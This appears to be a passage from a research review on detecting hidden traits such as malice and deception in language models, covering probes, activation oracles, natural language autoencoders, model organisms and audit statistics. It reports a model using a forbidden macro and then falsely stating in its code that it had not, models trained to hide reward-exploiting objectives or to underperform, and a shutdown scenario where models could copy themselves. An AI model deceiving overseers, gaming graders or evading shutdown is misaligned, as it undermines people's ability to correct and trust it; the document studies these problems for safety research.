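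Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that similar probes detected a model trained to be hostile but mostly missed one trained to see the same hostility as helpful. Generic questions don't require a description of the trait, but they rely on the model representing its own misbehaviour as dangerous, dishonest or unhelpful.

### Waiting for the model to do it

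The most direct approach is to collect a model's unprompted answers, sort them by whether they show the trait, and compare the activations of the two groups. Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception used this method. The scenarios gave the model a reason to deceive, so deceptive answers were common. The number of answers needed rises quickly for rarer behaviour.

Suppose a model does something malicious in one answer in 1,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

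n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

so a researcher needs about 3,000 answers to find a single example. A vector needs many more. If 100 examples are enough, 100,000 answers will supply them on average, but to be 95% sure of getting 100 the researcher needs about 117,000.

Computers can generate that many answers, but sorting them is harder. Suppose a judge model finds all 117 malicious answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That adds about 1,169 false alarms, so only 9% of the flagged answers are malicious. If the false alarms are otherwise typical answers, the vector will point in roughly the right direction but be about a tenth of its proper length, so noise can easily obscure it. If they have something in common, such as a blunt tone, the vector will mostly represent that. To remove the false alarms, someone would have to reread all of the nearly 1,300 flagged answers.

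The task gets much easier if the behaviour is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose it appears in 20% of the answers to one prompt in 200, and never elsewhere. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but once the researcher finds such a prompt, 500 answers to it will supply about 100 examples. The other 400 answers make a good comparison group because they respond to the same prompt. The vector computed from this comparison may not apply to other prompts.

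Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated a search for prompts with unexpected answers. They sampled 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and another model looked for something odd and edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. This method measures a disposition by changing the condition and watching the behaviour, and it needs no activations. But a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear in a sample of 30 only 3% of the time, so the method suits common behaviours.

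Sampling also assumes that the model behaves the same way during sampling as it does elsewhere. If none of 3,000 answers is malicious, the rate of malicious answers is probably below one in 1,000 for similar prompts. But a model that misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test may also give no malicious answers in the sample.

### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model acquired a trait during a known stage of training, researchers can run the same text through the versions from before and after that stage and subtract one set of activations from the other. For N texts, the average difference at a given layer is

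d = (1/N) Σ [h_after(x) − h_before(x)]

Both versions of the model are given the same text, so the effects of its subject largely cancel out when the two are compared. The comparison doesn't require either version to show the trait, or anyone to know what the trait is.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow subject shows up in activation differences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) applied that paper's test to six models they had trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, and most of the models behaved normally on other subjects. An AI investigator given the activation differences from innocuous prompts could usually still identify the subject of the bad advice.

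However, the investigator averaged only 2 out of 5. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues point out that higher scores may have been impossible, since most of the models did not misbehave in general. Even so, someone looking for a disposition needs to know whether a model is reckless, and identifying the subject as "finance" does not show that.

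A developer's full post-training is harder to study this way because it changes tone, refusals and much else at once, and d includes all of these changes. Comparing the model after successive stages helps narrow down which stage changed a trait. In OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that training on example answers suppressed impoliteness, but evil and sycophancy fell only at the next stage, when the model learned from preferences between answers. Developers can usually make this comparison because they have the model from every stage, but outsiders often have only the final version.

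A suitable earlier version may also not exist. If a direction for evil already works early in pretraining, comparing two later versions will not reveal it as new, even if the model has become more inclined to use it.

### Searching without labels

Researchers can also look for important directions and then work out what they mean. The simplest technique, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, that direction separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others, even though the analysis used no labels. But the researchers had chosen coding questions with and without the trigger, so they had built the difference into the data. With a random mixture of prompts, the largest difference might well be the language or the subject.

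A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant and nearly all of the weights f are zero for any one activation. Researchers then label each direction, often by looking at the texts that give it the largest weights. Nobody has to name a trait in advance, but someone has to recognise it among thousands of labels, and it has to be there to find.

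A sparse autoencoder may have no direction for a trait that rarely came up in its training text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a sparse autoencoder on general text and applied it to a model with a planted motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The autoencoder had a direction for one of the resulting quirks, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) instead applies sparse autoencoders to the differences between two models. That should leave less irrelevant material to search through, but it requires an earlier version of the model.

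To find unsupervised steering vectors, an algorithm searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Researchers repeat the search to get many different vectors, steer with each one and read what the model writes. This could reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to ask for. But if a vector makes the model threaten people, the steering may have created the threats, so researchers still need to check whether the model makes them without steering. The size of the change is also a poor measure of its importance, since a vector that makes the model slightly less honest may change far fewer tokens than one that makes it switch to French.

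### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a recent tool that uses a language model to answer questions in English about a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples, some of which paired activations from a conversation with questions about its system prompt, and tested them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. With 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. With a model that follows coded instructions and does not reveal them, the figures were 59% and 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret, the researchers got better results with a much cruder method, in which they began a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

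Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly because they weren't trained to express doubt. The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings moved the scores by up to 10%. One oracle explained an answer about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. An oracle asked whether a model is malicious could go wrong in the same way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the conversation from the activations and answer from that, in which case it provides no more information than reading the conversation would.

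Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which works without asking the model a question. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards both copies for minimizing ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two activations.

Anthropic has used the tool on behaviour that nobody requested. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a model with a planted motive, in which an AI investigator found the motive 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3%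 of the time without it. However, in *AuditBench* (2026), a larger set of such tests, tools that use activations did worse than the best tools that only question the model.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tool on lies that no instruction asked for. They wrote 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because information was missing, and kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably made the information up and did not admit it. Some of the tool's descriptions of the model's activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". When the model had made nothing up, only about 1% of the descriptions suggested that it had. This is close to what a measure of hidden dishonesty should do. But the results varied so much between training runs of the tool that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of it.

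The main doubt is whether the descriptions are true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the first copy always wrote "kind" for malicious activations and "malicious" for kind ones, and the second copy had learned the same code. The reconstructions would be perfect even though every description was wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions hardly affected reconstruction. This counts against a code hidden in the exact wording, but swapped meanings would survive paraphrasing.

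A complete swap is unlikely, because training starts from ordinary summaries of text. A single false claim in a mostly accurate description is a more realistic worry. If that claim is that the model means to deceive someone, the accurate parts are little help. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model preferred the true description of an activation to descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy with one, two or four claims made false, it preferred the true description only 56–64% of the time (chance is 50%).

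Better training may reduce the problem. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims briefly at the end of training, and the descriptions became more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had the second copy predict a range of activations that fit the description instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of invented claims. Training for longer is not enough, since some scores in Bazzani and Mossing's tests fell after the first 100 of 500 rounds even though reconstruction kept improving.

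Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report the most discouraging result for natural behaviour. They gave an AI predictor a conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change what the model did. Descriptions from an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never linked the two. The same kinds of tool had helped with planted behaviours, perhaps because a planted secret appears in the activations as something out of place in the conversation. The experiment tested whether the tools help explain behaviour that is already visible, so they could still help researchers notice behaviour that is not.

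The table shows what each method needs, with contrastive prompting for comparison. "Observed examples" means cases where the model showed the trait without being told to.

| Method | Cooperation from the model | A name for the trait | Observed examples | Access to weights | An earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prompting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third-person stories | Only to write about a character | Yes | No | Yes | Usually, a base model |
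| Generic questions | No | No, only a broad idea such as danger | Only to check the probe | Yes | No |
| Sorting unprompted answers | No | Yes, for the judge | Yes, many | Only to compare activations | No |
| Before-and-after comparison | No | No | No | Yes, for both versions | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Only when reading the labels | No | Yes | No |
| Unsupervised steering vectors | No | No | Only to confirm a lead | Yes | No |
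| Activation oracles | No | Usually, in the question | No | Yes | No |
| Natural language autoencoders | No | No | No | Yes | No |

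## How can a measure of a hidden trait be checked?

People usually check a measure by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. Researchers have no such cases for a hidden trait like secret malice, because identifying the malicious models would already require a way to detect malice. They can instead check whether the measure's results fit a wider pattern of weaker evidence, or deliberately give a model the trait and test whether the measure detects it.

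### Validity without a right answer

Psychologists had the same problem in the 1950s with traits such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a "construct" as an attribute that researchers assume people have and that affects their test results. When no single outcome is an adequate standard for the attribute, they proposed judging a test by its construct validity, which means whether its results as a whole fit the theory of that attribute.

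Their example is an invented test that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation alone could mean the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and they barely correlate with the students' career aims. We would expect this pattern if the test measures anxiety, but not if it measures ambition.

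A measure can end up better than the evidence that first supported it. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose in things that felt hot, but thermometers gave more consistent results than touch, so people now trust them over their hands. Similarly, a trait vector for sycophancy would first have to agree with readers about obvious flattery, but it could in principle later detect sycophancy that they miss. Disagreements are hard to interpret, though. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures that should correlate do not, either measure may be wrong, or the idea of the trait may be. Any of these could explain the poor match that Martorell and Bianchi found between models' ratings of their own happiness and the probe readings.

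### Two traits measured in two ways

Two measures may also agree only because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in a grid. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods (convergent validity). They should also agree more than scores for different traits do, even when those different traits are measured by the same method (discriminant validity).

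Real tests often fail such checks. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on honesty, courtesy, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Their ratings of honesty correlated at 0.78 with their ratings of school drive, but at only 0.12 with the test's scores for honesty. The test was unreliable, which lowers any correlation with it, but correcting for that raises the 0.12 to only about 0.22. The honesty ratings seem to have reflected a child's general good opinion of a classmate more than the classmate's honesty.

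Suppose researchers have 60 versions of a language model that differ slightly in their training, and want to check vectors for sycophancy and deceptiveness. They project each version's answers to ordinary questions onto both vectors. They also count how often each version flatters and deceives in realistic scenarios, with no instruction to do either. Two traits and two methods give four scores, with six correlations between them. The table shows two ways the results might come out. (These numbers are invented.)

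| Scores compared | What they share | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, sycophantic behaviour | Trait | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Deceptiveness vector, deceptive behaviour | Trait | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy vector, deceptiveness vector | Method | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Sycophantic behaviour, deceptive behaviour | Method | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy vector, deceptive behaviour | Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
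| Deceptiveness vector, sycophantic behaviour | Neither | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The first outcome supports the vectors. Each one predicts the matching behaviour much better than it predicts the other, and the two vectors overlap only a little.

In the second outcome, the vectors rank the 60 versions almost identically and predict neither behaviour. Both vectors may mostly represent obedience, because instructions to flatter and to deceive both ask a well-behaved model to act against its training, while the opposite instructions ask for what it would do anyway. The researchers could check by counting how often each version follows harmless but odd instructions, such as avoiding the letter "e". If that count correlates at 0.80 with both vectors, then both measure obedience. A reliability test would not have revealed this, because an obedience score can be stable when the prompts change.

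The matrix is more informative when its methods differ more. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses a matrix to compare a new questionnaire with an established Big Five one. Both rely on what the models say about themselves, so agreement between them would be closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The study's more useful comparison, between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of 2,500 answers to behavioural prompts, found a gap between self-description and behaviour. Even 25 models are few for this purpose, since a correlation below about 0.40 could easily be due to chance.

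A version that deceives only when it seems to be unobserved may get a low score for behaviour, which would make a vector that correctly gave it a high score look wrong. Testing more models would not remove this limit.

### Planting a trait and looking for it

Model organisms avoid this limit because their traits are planted deliberately. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five that misbehave only when the system prompt suggests little oversight. One answers a practical question without mentioning a danger that the user is plainly in. Each has a control model trained on the same user prompts with good answers. If a measure flags both models, it is probably detecting the subject of the training rather than the misbehaviour.

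Training does not always instill the intended trait. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to put the user's wishes first, but when they questioned it, its answers still described it as working for the grader 5% of the time and for OpenAI's leadership 7% of the time.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used a model organism to test human investigators. They trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, then trained it not to admit this. The biases were fictional, so, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes, an outsider could not detect them by reading the model's answers alone. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. One useful tool was a sparse autoencoder. The study also introduced a technique of having the model write the user's next message instead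 of its own reply, since a model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

Three out of four is encouraging, but all four teams studied the same model, and nobody can repeat the test with investigators who already know the answer. *AuditBench* replaced the teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained to deny it. The investigator could always chat with the model and had one additional tool at a time. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The table shows some of the results.

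| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model prompts it to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of its answers | 51.6% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | 22.3% |

The honesty vector came from contrasting honest answers with dishonest ones. The investigator did worse with it than with no tool, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

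Having a model write users' messages worked well on one that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use activations helped with this model. But many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The model was reproducing its training examples, so this method helps only if a trait came from examples as distinctive as these.

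These scores do not show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, because every model had something to find and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also tested harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and the researchers limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. Investigators did much worse in the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran with deliberately underperforming models.

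### Are planted traits too easy to find?

Researchers usually plant a trait by training a model briefly on one subject. This may leave marks that a trait would not leave if it developed during ordinary training, among millions of unrelated examples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI investigator that could see how training had changed a model's activations was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of that training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The activation differences were measured on the first few words of random web pages, so the models carried the subject of their training into unrelated text.

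Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a trait matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes when food came up, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An activation oracle led to the right quirk 41% of the time on average. The figure was 11% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's ordinary post-training data, which is closer to how a natural trait would arise, and 16% when the model had learned the quirk from answers written by another model organism.

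This strongly supports the objection. Two tools could swap places in a ranking just because someone planted the same quirk differently. The proposed remedies are less certain. *Narrow Finetuning* found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the marks, but when Szablewski and colleagues tested this in eight cases, the oracle did worse in two, better in two and about the same in four.

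Artificial training can also make a trait harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe an organism trained to give only one-word decisions, which then gave no reasons when an investigator asked for them. Across 19 organisms, a simple tool that translates activations into likely words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that an organism is still as capable as the original model and writes like it. They also suggest averaging the two models' parameters,

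W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism

where a smaller q brings the organism closer to the original but weakens the planted trait.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues still defend artificial tests, although their tools did not help predict natural behaviour. They argue that people most need these tools when nothing else can check the answer, such as when a model may have recognised a test without saying so. A tool's accuracy in those cases is unknown, so the best available evidence is its accuracy on similar questions with checkable answers, and failing those is a bad sign. This seems right, but passing is weaker evidence that a tool works than failing is that it doesn't. A trait that is both natural and hidden could differ from planted traits, which are hidden but artificial, and from the behaviours that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied, which are natural but visible.

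### Lies that nobody can label

Even visible cases of deception are hard to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

A misleading act may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test whether the dog gives up when the owner looks sceptical. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like this dog than like a poker player who bluffs.

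A model may also be role-playing. In one question from the MASK honesty benchmark, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", which suggests it was writing fiction. When the researchers asked the model who would likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

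Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, getting Gemini to say otherwise was very hard. Its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would solve these problems, but concluded that they do not. Training shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes, so an organism that gives false answers may still be doing so by reflex. Training it to hide a belief more thoroughly also removes the evidence that it has the belief. Cooney and colleagues' model partly addresses this, because it denies knowing the user's gender but uses feminine forms in French.

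Detectors trained on simple lies may still work on strategic ones, but nobody can yet demonstrate that they do. Smith and colleagues say the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the deceiver says. Claude Mythos Preview's denial that it had used a forbidden macro comes close to this. A few such cases can show whether a detector responds at all, but they are too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

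### One conversation in a thousand

Most alarms from a detector of rare malice are false, as with a judge model that sorts unprompted answers. Suppose the detector catches 90% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and one conversation in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 11 in 12 of its alarms are false.

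For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To be 95% confident that it is that low, researchers would need about 3,300 harmless conversations without a single false alarm. Assuming that ordinary conversations are harmless could make even a perfect detector fail this check. If one in 1,000 were malicious, the detector would correctly flag it, and researchers would wrongly measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

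A second detector with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both detectors would flag the same 81 malicious conversations and only about 10 of the harmless ones, so 89% of the conversations flagged by both would be malicious. But if both detectors react to any harmless discussion of crime, the second adds almost nothing. For much the same reason, Campbell and Fiske asked for methods that were as different as possible.

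A researcher who wants only the overall rate of malice doesn't need to know which alarms are real. If the detector flags a share λ of conversations, catches a share s of the malicious ones and has a false alarm rate of f, the estimated rate is

(λ − f) / (s − f)

In the example, λ is 1.089%, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. But suppose the model is never malicious and the false alarm rate is actually 1.1%, while the researcher believes it is 1%. The formula then gives 0.11%, or about one conversation in 890, entirely because of the error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate.

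### What a clean audit shows

How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how often the same search finds something when it is there. Suppose that before an audit, the chance that a model has a certain hidden trait is 10%. If the audit detects the trait in a share d of the models that have it, and never accuses a harmless model, the chance after a clean result is

0.10 (1 − d) / (0.10 (1 − d) + 0.90)

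The table uses two detection rates from *AuditBench*, 58% for the best tool and 22% for the average tool on the hardest group of models, along with two others for comparison.

| Detection rate | Chance of the trait after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

At a detection rate of 22%, the audit has barely changed anything.

Repeating the audit may not help much either. If each of five audits had an independent 58% chance of finding the trait, five clean results would reduce the 10% chance that the model has the trait to about 0.15%. But if the tool always finds the same 58% of traits and never finds the rest, repeating it would leave the chance at 4.5%. Real audits probably fall between these two cases. Using chat alone, the investigator in *AuditBench* found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring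 to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

An auditing agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The rate for natural traits could be even lower if they are harder to find than planted ones. Before reporting that a model shows no sign of malice, researchers should at least confirm that the same measure, in the same scenarios, detects malice in a model trained to be malicious.

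Evaluators should also check that the model had a real chance to misbehave. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which a model works on a task and has an opportunity to weaken some control over itself. In one scenario, models could have copied themselves elsewhere before a shutdown. Several scored zero, but the transcripts showed that they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered copying themselves. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 runs, its true rate in such runs is probably below 0.3%. But if it noticed the opportunity in only 50 of them, the rate among runs where it notices could be as high as about 6%.
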